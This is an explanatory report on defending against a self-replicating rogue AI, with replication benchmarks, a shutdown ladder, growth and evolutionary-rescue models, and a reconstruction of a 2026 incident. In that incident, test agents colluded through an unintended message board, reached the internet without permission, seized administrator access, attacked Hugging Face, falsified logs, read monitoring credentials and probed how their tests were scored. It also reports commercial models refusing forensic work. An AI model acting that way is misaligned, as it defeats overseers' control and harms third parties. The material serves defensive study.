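# Limits on early, overwhelming action against a self-replicating rogue AI

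## What is overwhelming early escalation, and why would defenders want it?

A rogue AI acts outside the control of its developer and its operator, in ways that neither intended. If such a system could copy itself onto other people's computers, defenders would have to stop many copies instead of finding and turning off one machine. Each copy is a running instance together with the model weights, hardware and credentials it needs to keep going. Overwhelming early escalation is the policy of using the strongest available measures against all known copies at once, soon after the first sign of replication. The alternative, graduated escalation, starts with mild, narrow measures and strengthens them only as they fail.

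Nobody has observed a self-replicating population of rogue AI. The evidence consists of laboratory tests in which researchers told models to copy themselves, a few incidents in which models got out of test environments and into other people's systems, and a theory of population growth that draws heavily on biology. Most of the argument for acting early and with overwhelming force comes from that theory. A population that keeps doubling is easiest to destroy while it is small, and weak countermeasures give it time to find ways around them.

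### What a copy needs

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces. A copy cannot run without them, and they take up a lot of storage. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a mid-sized Qwen model whose weights fill about 119 gigabytes. Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and no company can switch them off. A rogue copy of a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights on its own servers, would first have to steal or recreate the weights.

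The weights need accelerators, the specialised processors (usually GPUs) that run a large model at a useful speed. The 119-gigabyte model took two of Nvidia's H100 chips, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour. A smaller Qwen model with 27 billion parameters ran on a single older A100, at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, a thousand small copies would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day, so a rogue population that paid for its computing would need a steady income. Each copy also needs a server program to run the model and a harness, the program through which the model issues commands and keeps track of its work. It also needs credentials, the passwords, keys and accounts that let it access or rent other machines.

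A rogue AI can steal computing power instead of paying for it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm (malware that spreads by replicating itself from machine to machine) that ran an open-weight model on the GPUs of the computers it had broken into, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra. Infected machines too weak to run a model extended the worm's reach and sent their reasoning queries to an infected GPU machine upstream. An infected printer or camera of this sort is not a full copy, since it depends on a processor elsewhere. Defenders who count infected machines will therefore overestimate the number of self-sufficient copies, and they may do better to target the GPU machines first.

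### From breakout to replication

News reports use "escape" for several different events. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking into a system, breaking out of one, full escape, and infiltration by an AI insider. Breaking in and breaking out have happened, most prominently in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Sourbut wrote in October 2026 that full escape and insider infiltration "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby". The distinction affects the choice of response because a model that has broken out of its test environment may still run on its developer's servers, where the developer can stop it. The developer loses that option once copies run on hardware it does not control.

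Concern about self-replicating AI predates any model capable enough to justify it. In July 2023 METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI agent gathers resources, copies itself and adapts to new obstacles. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes the early test tasks, which were modest. In one, the agent had to set up GPT-J, an old open model, on a rented server. In another, it had to write a script that would restart the agent whenever the machine rebooted. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), as summarized by Air and colleagues, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. That analysis shifted attention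 from whether one model can copy itself to what a population of such agents could do and whether anyone could shut it down.

Tests of self-replication have since become much harder. Pan and colleagues required the model to transfer its own weights to another machine and run there. An open-weight model with 32 billion parameters managed this in 70% of trials, though the researchers had given it access to the target. RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, splits the job into obtaining resources, obtaining the weights, installing them on new hardware and staying there. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the five best models of the third quarter of 2025 did well at obtaining money and computing power but poorly at copying themselves onto machines and keeping their access. The institute adds that even a perfect score would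 not prove that a model could replicate in the wild, since the tasks are simplified and RepliBench tests each skill separately.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether an AI agent could carry out all the steps of self-replication in sequence. They placed an agent on one machine and told it to break into another, which ran a web application with a single deliberate flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, extract login details, gain full control, copy over the weights and harness, and start a working model. A run counted as a success only if the new model answered queries. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task; Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Over a similar span, OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. Because these closed models had no access to their own weights,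 they had to install Qwen's. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which copied its own weights, also reached 33%. In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen one prompt on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each replica attacking the next target.

In a Toronto-led experiment, Guan and colleagues tested how a worm spreads through a network rather than along a chain. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common real-world weaknesses. The worm reached 20.4 machines on average and copied itself through as many as seven generations. It also read published advisories during the runs and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended.

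All of these results measure what models can do when instructed. Air and colleagues told the agent which target to attack, gave it no defences to overcome, and left login details in places where real web applications seldom keep them. They think the likely bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. The ability to replicate also does not imply an inclination to do so. Air and colleagues report that models' scores on the AI Security Institute's replication tests climbed from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but that the institute did not see any model try to copy itself unprompted during its testing. However, the Palisade tests probably understate what later models can do, since the newest closed model tested dates from March 2026 and rates rose from 6% to 81% in under a year. Developers have meanwhile relaxed their rules. Anthropic has dropped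 autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release.

### The ladder of responses

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI on a ladder with six rungs. Each rung is generally blunter and more expensive than the one below.

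| Rung | Action | Who would take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect voluntarily, revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts or keys that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer does not control |
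| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the network | Network carriers, internet exchanges, hosting sites | Many private parties must act, and one missed path is enough |
| 6 | Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

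Graduated escalation starts at the bottom of this ladder and moves up when a rung fails. In overwhelming early escalation, defenders launch one coordinated action as soon as they see replication. They revoke every credential, shut down the model wherever the developer can reach it, and have facilities and networks cut off the remaining known copies. They cut grid power only to a site that the other measures cannot stop. The ladder ranks measures by cost and bluntness, so a higher rung does not necessarily stop more copies. Model-level shutdown can stop thousands of copies at once if they all run on the developer's servers, while cutting the power to a building stops only the copies inside it. "Overwhelming" therefore refers to how many copies the combined measures stop, and a response can be overwhelming without using the top rung.

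Colgan and colleagues were mainly concerned with a single system rather than a spreading one. Their example is an agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for commercial cyber operations and runs in a leased data center. Over several weeks it gains access to a few hundred organisations, creates new credentials for itself and feeds the firm false logs. They give four reasons why the lower rungs might all fail in such a case: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the monitoring and credentials against their owners, or people cannot agree quickly enough that control is lost. A capable system could bring about each of these by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a reason beyond lost time to avoid a slow climb, since every failed rung warns the system and gives it another chance to interfere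 with the next.

They also limit their own analysis to agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Against an agent that can move to new hardware faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order, they write, pulling the plug is unlikely to work. (Even for a system that stays put, they conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly.)

In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant describes an exercise in Washington in which the AI went conspicuously rogue and the players had every server unplugged internationally. This took a few months, and by then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players judged that they had lost. The exercise reflects what its players and designers believe, so it can't show that a real system would survive this way. But it does illustrate why people who have thought about the scenario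 worry about the speed of a shutdown as much as its size.

### The arithmetic of growth and regrowth

Let N₀ be the number of copies at the start and d the doubling time, the time in which their number doubles if nothing stops them. After a time t there are

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

copies. With a doubling time of two days, ten copies become 320 after ten days and 10,240 after twenty. This is the plainest argument for acting early. To bring the expected number of survivors below one, a strike on the first day must stop more than 90% of the copies. Ten days later it must stop more than 99.7%, and after twenty days more than 99.99%.

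The same formula gives the population's growth when defenders climb the ladder slowly. If they spend one day on each rung before moving to the next, the five moves from monitoring to grid power take five days, and the population grows almost sixfold. If they spend a week on each rung, it grows by a factor of about 185,000, unless it runs out of machines first.

Now suppose that defenders strike with coverage f, the share of all copies that the measure reaches and stops. A fraction 1 − f survives. If the survivors go on doubling as before, the population returns to its old size after a time of

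d × log₂(1/(1 − f)).

With d = 2 days, a strike that stops 99% of copies sets the population back about 13 days, and one that stops 99.9% sets it back about 20. Each further tenfold cut in the number of surviving copies adds 6.6 days, however much harder it is to achieve. A strike this thorough would be a great success in most police operations, but here it only delays the AI by two or three weeks unless defenders use that time to find the remaining copies.

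Defenders can also keep removing copies. If the population doubles every d days, it multiplies by 2^(1/d) each day. When defenders remove a share q of the copies each day, the population shrinks only if q is greater than 1 − 2^(−1/d). For a doubling time of two days, that threshold is about 29%, so the population would still grow if defenders removed a quarter of the copies every day.

| Doubling time | 90% coverage buys | 99% coverage buys | 99.9% coverage buys | Removal needed to shrink the population |
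|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.3 hours | 6.6 hours | 10 hours | 50% an hour |
| 1.6 days | 5 days | 11 days | 16 days | 35% a day |
| 2 days | 7 days | 13 days | 20 days | 29% a day |
| 10 days | 33 days | 66 days | 100 days | 7% a day |

No one knows which row is most realistic. If the worm of Guan and colleagues started from one machine and grew steadily to 20.4 in seven days, it doubled about every 1.6 days, but it spread on a small network full of known weaknesses, and the count includes devices that could not run a model. The one-hour row roughly matches the Palisade chain, in which each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to produce the next. Doubling every hour for a day would turn one copy into nearly 17 million. Vulnerable GPU servers would run out long before that, and the search for each new one would slow growth from the start. The ten-day row may be more realistic if copies have to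 search for hardware or earn the money to rent it. The defenders' position looks far better in that case, because they win by removing 7% of copies a day.

Chance also helps the defenders while there are few copies. The formulas describe averages, but a population of three can die out because one server crashes, one bill goes unpaid and one administrator notices a strange process. Bad luck of this kind will not eliminate three thousand copies.

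Repeated strikes could remove the need for near-perfect coverage, but only if later strikes work as well as the first. If each weekly strike stops 99% of copies, a population that doubles every two days shrinks to about a ninth of its size each week, and ten thousand copies are gone in about five weeks. But the copies that survive the first strike will tend to be the ones on machines nobody had listed, or in countries that ignored the request. Their descendants may inherit the same advantage, which would make later strikes less effective.

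### Evolutionary rescue

Biologists call what could happen next evolutionary rescue, in which a population survives deadly conditions because resistant variants spread before it dies out. The review *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* credits Gomulkiewicz and Holt with coining the term for a population that starts to decline after an abrupt change and escapes extinction by evolving. The population's size over time traces a U. It falls at first, so the treatment appears to be working, but the descendants of a few resistant members are multiplying, and eventually their growth outweighs the loss of ordinary members.

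Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, derive the chance that this happens when a single mutation is enough to confer resistance. Their result, in approximate form, is

P ≈ 1 − exp[−2 · N₀ · (s − r) · (p₀ + u/r)].

N₀ is the population size when conditions change. The ordinary members then decline at a rate r per generation, so a large r means a harsh environment. The resistant variant has a benefit s, and its carriers grow at about s − r, so they can rescue the population only if s is larger than r. Even then, most resistant lines die out by chance while they are still tiny, and each resistant individual has roughly a 2(s − r) chance of founding a lasting line.

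The last bracket covers the two sources of resistance. Some individuals may already be resistant at the start. Their share of the population is p₀, so there are N₀p₀ of them. Others acquire resistance by mutation, at a rate u per generation, while the population declines. A slower decline leaves more parents in which new mutations can arise, and the expected number of new mutants before extinction is N₀u/r.

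Orr and Unckless use r = 0.00333, s = 0.01 and u = one in a million in one of their simulations. With these values and no resistance at the start, the formula gives a 4% chance of rescue for a population of 10,000, 33% for 100,000 and 98% for a million, which is a reason to strike early, while the population is small. Striking harder also lowers the chance of rescue. Doubling r, which makes the treatment harsher, cuts the chance for a population of 100,000 from 33% to about 10%, because it reduces both the supply of new mutants and the growth of each.

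Harsher action helps less when resistance already exists. If one individual in a thousand in the population of 100,000 is resistant from the start, the chance of rescue is 82%, and doubling r only lowers it to 54%. A rogue AI population could be even harder to eliminate. If copies beyond the defenders' reach double every two days, their number grows by 41% a day. With a generation of one day and the correction that Orr and Unckless recommend for such large effects, each of these copies has a better than even chance of founding a new population, and the chance that at least one of three does so is about 92%.

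Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, exposed hundreds of populations of a soil bacterium to a range of doses of streptomycin. As the theory predicts, population size and initial genetic diversity both influenced which populations persisted and evolved resistance. Every treated population shrank at first, and those that shrank least were the most likely to recover.

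In the experiment closest to the choice between graduated and overwhelming escalation, Lindsey, Gallie and colleagues (2013) exposed bacterial populations to an antibiotic, raising its concentration abruptly for some and gradually for others. Their paper, *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate*, concluded that rescue depends on a slower rise. A gradual increase can help the bacteria because a mutation that protects against a low dose keeps its carriers alive long enough for some of their descendants to acquire a second one, which protects against a higher dose. When the full dose arrives at once, the carriers of the first mutation die before the second can appear. On this view, escalating in steps can help the target adapt to the stronger measures that follow.

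Some models of populations in connected habitats are exceptions to this theory. In them, rescue is more likely when the whole habitat degrades quickly than when it degrades progressively, particularly if individuals migrate a lot and compete strongly. AI copies might fit that description fairly well, since they can move between machines in an hour and would compete for the limited number of GPU servers they could reach. A strike that removed the ordinary copies without closing the security holes they had used would leave those servers free for the resistant copies.

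### Where the analogy with bacteria may fail

Evolutionary rescue applies to AI copies only if they differ in ways that affect their survival and new copies inherit those differences. Neither condition is certain. Copying a file of weights introduces almost no mutations, and copies with identical weights and an identical harness might share a weakness, so that a single patch or blocked service would stop them all. In that case p₀ and u are close to zero, and the formula overstates the difficulty of the defenders' task.

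The weights are only part of a copy, though. In the Palisade runs, the agents transferred the files in different ways and set up each replica with different folders, start-up scripts and configurations. The replicas in the chain across three continents received the original prompt from their predecessors, so at least instructions can pass from copy to copy. Location could also be inherited, if copies on one provider's machines mostly spread to other machines of the same provider. Nobody has tested whether any of these differences would decide which copies survive a real strike.

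In other respects, the comparison with bacteria may understate the threat. Bacteria mutate at random and cannot study an antibiotic to work out a defence. The worm of Guan and colleagues revised its approach after failed attacks and used newly published information within a single run. Copies that communicate could also share a successful method with all the others at once, whereas in the model of Orr and Unckless resistance spreads only from parent to offspring. Such adaptation could be much faster than any realistic value of u would suggest. It would also somewhat weaken the case for a single sudden strike, since the survivors of a failed strike would learn what the defenders can do.

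In the model, conditions change once and then stay fixed, but defenders learn too, and a security team that has watched some copies survive can change its method before the next attempt. The treatment in the model also reaches the whole population on the same day. An antibiotic spreads through a flask by itself, but a strike on copies in several countries reaches only those that somebody has found and has the power to stop. Defenders who act as soon as they see the first copy may therefore miss many others, so they have to weigh an early strike against a later, more complete one.

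## How long do defenders take to notice?

The case for striking early depends on defenders learning early that there is a rogue AI to strike. First, its activity must leave a trace in a log. A monitoring tool or an attentive employee must then flag that trace, and someone must work out what the alert means. The detection lag ends when a person able to act understands the situation. After that, someone must still order a stop and technicians must carry it out, and any copies keep multiplying in the meantime.

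Each of these steps can fail while the others work. A log can hold a complete record that nobody reads, and someone can receive an alert promptly but misjudge it. The best evidence on how these steps work with AI agents comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the companies involved later published the date, and often the exact minute, of nearly every step.

### Eight weeks of warnings

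According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 12 May 2026 an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note asking for it on an internal server from which OpenAI's agents downloaded software. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody had intended. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet. At about that time, two weeks after the first note, an internal team noticed both the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. These were the two behaviours that would matter most in July, and the activity continued after the team noticed it.

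The first alert came on 27 June, 46 days after the first note, when a security tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the shared server and using it to reach other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not need to stop. The scan may have seemed less alarming because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe machines. The responders also missed the most serious breach, in which agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before.

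Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. This time the responders found the unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident. The response was fast, but it dealt with the compromised server and not with the agents' behaviour. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had come across it eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The model that would lead the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board existed, so replacing the server could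 not remove what the model had learned there.

### How two companies found one incident

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks and meant each to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. Within a few hours of its first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. Many of them had impossible tasks and searched Hugging Face for clues to how the test scored their answers.

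About 700 agents took part in the attack. At 04:38 on 11 July they extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face production machine, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on one. In under 13 hours they went from running code on a single machine to having administrator access across several of the company's clusters. OpenAI's timeline contains no alert during these events. Many of the runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI learned of the attack only after it was over.

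Hugging Face did much better at noticing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system in which a language model sorts through security signals, and several of those signals taken together exposed the intrusion. The company needed about two days from the first loss of data to the cutoff. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down. (OpenAI had similar luck with the calendar. Its alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday.)

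Working out what had happened was harder. The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events, far too many for people to read in the time available, so the responders turned to leading commercial AI models. They had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on its own hardware, and did in hours what would usually have taken days. Nobody has said how long the refusals delayed the team, but Hugging Face now advises other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident.

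When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one, let alone which model. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data. Both companies had logged the same attack, Hugging Face at the target and OpenAI at the source, but nobody had yet compared the logs.

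OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face by asking Hugging Face to cancel some passwords, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls his favourite detail of the affair. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by internal accounts connected with the shared server. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and the company saw no link to Hugging Face at first. Investigators traced the activity to an account on an outside service where agents had been storing material, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files. When they contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in on its systems. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's server and the same outside account.

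The timing of the discovery owed a good deal to chance. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, no alert would have come on 19 July, and the companies might have taken much longer to compare notes. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, drawing on Reuters, put the gap between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's realisation at at least a week. The dates OpenAI later published put it at 12 days from the renewed internet access and 23 days from the first alert.

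### Stopping the agents

OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 on 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account. Some of these agents ran on a different model and regained administrator access with keys and code they had come across from the earlier attacks. The activity that OpenAI had missed in early July was therefore still doing damage after many of the runs behind it had ended.

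Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI blocked the test from running and denied network access to the environment where the agents had worked. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

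Much of this later work was precautionary, since the dangerous runs had stopped on the 19th and 20th. But even though OpenAI owned the hardware and needed nobody's permission, it took six days after the shutdown of the whole family to find and stop the last version. Defenders searching for copies on strangers' machines would be unlikely to be faster.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First shared message (12 May) to first alert (27 June) | 46 days |
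| First alert to the discovery that it was one incident (20 July) | 23 days |
| Renewed internet access (8 July) to the alert of 19 July | 11.5 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face (11 July) to the same alert | 8.3 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) to the discovery | 4 days |
| Alert of 19 July to the first stopped runs | 5.6 hours |
| Discovery to the last shutdown (29 July) | 9 days |

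OpenAI's own test runs had launched the agents, which were not self-replicating, and stopping those runs stopped them. If a rogue AI had begun copying itself when these agents regained internet access on 8 July, and defenders had again taken until 20 July to understand what was happening, it would have had 12 days to spread. A population that doubled every two days would have grown 64-fold in that time, while one that doubled every ten days would have grown only 2.3-fold.

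In this hypothetical case, the population would have grown by about 8% in the 5.6 hours between alert and action, so a stronger or quicker weapon would have made little difference. Earlier recognition would have helped a great deal, and responders already had most of the information they needed on 27 June, 11 days before the agents returned to the internet.

### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have been faster?

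OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI systems that check its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. It says the expanded monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began early on 11 July, so the page would have come by early on 10 July. That is more than nine days before the alert OpenAI actually received, and about two days after the agents regained internet access. The hypothetical population above would have roughly doubled by then, instead of growing 64-fold.

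METR's findings make the claim fairly plausible. The agents made some effort to falsify the record of their actions, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, where they wrote openly about cheating and joining the attack, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty of evidence to work with.

This claim calls for some caution, though, because OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for, and did not report the system's false alarm rate. This kind of monitor also depends on models continuing to write down their plans. An alert does not stop a run unless someone acts on it, and the people who received the 27 June alert investigated it and let the run continue. OpenAI has tried to address this with a rule that teams should pause an activity if they cannot clear it within 30 minutes.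 Such a rule would probably have helped more in June than an earlier alert.

Even a perfect version of this system would cover only OpenAI's own machines. If a copy ran on a rented or stolen server, its reasoning would not pass through any of the company's monitors. Whoever owned or managed that server would have the first chance to notice it.

### How long intruders go unnoticed elsewhere

For human intruders, security firms measure a similar delay called dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the cases that Google's incident-response firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) links the rise to intruders who stay on network equipment that ordinary monitoring does not cover. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and were told by outsiders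 in the rest.

OpenAI's 12 days were therefore about normal, and Hugging Face's two days were very good. But the median combines very different kinds of intruder. Criminals who want a ransom eventually have to reveal themselves, whereas for spies and for North Korean workers who get remote IT jobs under false identities, the median was 122 days. Intruders using one family of hidden malware stayed for nearly 400 days in some cases. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of the original break-in was gone by the time anyone became suspicious.

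Like the spies, a rogue AI would want to stay hidden, but it would find this harder. A large model occupies expensive processors, and their owner may notice slow jobs or a higher bill. But these figures cover only the intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the true detection times are probably longer.

Growth makes a population easier to notice, because every new copy is another chance for someone to spot one. Suppose each copy runs the same risk of discovery every day, with a median time to discovery of 14 days, and the population starts from a single copy and doubles every two days. The chance that someone has noticed a copy then reaches 50% within about five days, when there are only about six copies. If the copies hide as well as spies do, with a median of 122 days, it reaches 50% after 11 days, when there are about 43 copies. These estimates assume that copies are discovered independently,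 which would be too optimistic if they all used the same good hiding place.

These numbers are encouraging for defenders, but they measure how long it takes to notice a single break-in. The machine's owner would probably wipe it, change the passwords and get on with other work. Hugging Face caught its intruders within two days and published what it knew, but did not learn until 20 July that they were OpenAI's agents. For a self-replicating population, the equivalent delay would run from the cleaning of the first server until someone realised that other servers were compromised.

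### How fast worm defences had to react

Computer worms gave defenders the same problem on a much shorter timescale. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours by exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Two years later, *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, used the outbreak to calculate how quickly a defence would have to work. The paper's "reaction time" covers detecting the worm, warning everyone involved and switching on the countermeasure, so it includes both the detection lag and the time needed to order and carry out a stop.

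In the simulation, 360,000 vulnerable machines were scattered among 4.3 billion internet addresses, and each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second. A defence counted as completely effective if, with 95% certainty, no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

One defence was address blacklisting, in which every network ignores traffic from machines known to carry the worm. It worked only if defenders listed each infected machine within 20 minutes. An infected machine tried ten addresses a second, and only about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so it took about 20 minutes on average to find its next victim. If defenders blacklisted it sooner, it infected fewer than one other machine on average and the outbreak died out.

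The alternative was content filtering, in which networks block any message containing the worm's recognisable code, whoever sends it. One sample is enough to block every copy, so defenders could take up to two hours to start. To limit infections to 10% against a faster worm that tried 100 addresses a second, they had to start filtering within 18 minutes or blacklisting within three. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within two minutes.

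All of these figures assume that the whole internet takes part. Moore and colleagues also tested the more realistic case in which only some networks filter, keeping the two-hour reaction time that had been enough before. When three quarters of customer networks took part, Code-Red still reached more than 25% of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers held it below 5%, because so much traffic passes through them. But against the worm that made 100 tries a second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, however quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the rest. A quicker reaction therefore cannot make up for gaps in coverage if a population grows fast enough.

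AI copies would probably spread much more slowly than Code-Red. At the simulated rate, the worm doubled about every 14 minutes in its early stages. Just sending the 119-gigabyte Qwen model that Air and colleagues used takes 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Each new copy in the Palisade chain took 30 to 60 minutes, even with suitable processors already available at the other end.

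An AI could make up some of that time by choosing its targets. Code-Red wasted nearly all its attempts on addresses with nothing to infect. An AI might also be harder to filter. Moore and colleagues point out that content filtering works no better than blacklisting against a worm that keeps changing its code, and Guan and colleagues' worm changed its methods from one target to the next. Defenders would be safer assuming that they will have to find and isolate copies one at a time.

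In that case, the reasoning behind the 20-minute threshold also applies to AI copies. The population shrinks if defenders stop each copy before it has, on average, produced another. If the population would otherwise double steadily, a copy takes about 1.44 times the doubling time to produce another. Defenders would therefore have an average of 87 minutes per copy if the population doubled every hour, just under three days if it doubled every two days, and about 14 days if it doubled every ten. Hugging Face's two days would be fast enough for a population that doubled every two days, provided that every other victim was as fast, but OpenAI's 12 days would be far too slow. The median dwell time of 14 days doesn't show that defenders would be fast enough even for the slowest population, because the threshold applies to the average. A few intruders stay for 122 or 400 days, which pulls the average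 well above the median.

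## How would anyone know what they are facing and who is responsible?

Hugging Face had shut out its intruders by 13 July 2026, but for another week it could not have told other victims which model to look for or which company to call. Security specialists call this missing knowledge attribution. For a suspected rogue AI, it consists of the answers to four separate questions:

- Is a person directing the activity?
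- Which model is it, and who controls that model?
- Do incidents in different places belong to one population?
- Where are the copies running?

Defenders may be able to answer one of these while knowing nothing about the others.

### Why the questions come apart

People can direct an agent to varying degrees. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes an agent that received a single human prompt, then listed possible targets, judged their weaknesses and launched attacks. When one kind of target wasn't valuable enough, it looked for a more valuable one. A person started the campaign, but the agent chose the victims. Defenders most need to know whether someone could call the agent off, and whether that person would start another if the defenders removed it.

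Knowing which model carried out an intrusion does not establish who directed it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical network whose logs show an intruding agent that identifies itself as a version of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic may have built the model but had no part in the intrusion, since the agent could be working for one of Anthropic's many customers. The agent could also be a different model using Claude's name.

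Responders can just as easily miscount the actors involved. In January 2026, a social network for AI agents called Moltbook attracted more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that only 17,000 people were behind them, an average of nearly 90 accounts each. Responders can also mistake a single population of AI copies for many unrelated break-ins, each of which looks too small to justify a strong response.

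An attack may not come from the computers where the model runs. According to OpenAI, one of its agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to launch the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who traced the attack to that application and cut it off would have harmed another victim and left the model running on OpenAI's servers.

The table lists four possible explanations for the same suspicious activity. The best first move and the consequences of getting it wrong differ in each case.

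| What it is | Who can stop it | Sensible first move | If defenders misjudge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign state's operation | The state, or the provider if the model is hosted | Remove the intruders and put pressure on the state | They may share their plans with the attacker |
| A stolen closed model | Whoever controls each machine | Ask the developer how to recognise the copies | The developer shuts down its own servers and the stolen copies keep running |
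| An open-weight model | Whoever controls each machine | Isolate the machines and close the holes it used | They lose time looking for a company with an off switch |
| A company's own runaway test | The company | Call the company | They chase the attack across other victims' machines |

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have tried to find out how officials would handle this uncertainty. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Across the four runs, 50 participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND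 and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, but only one person in the third had.

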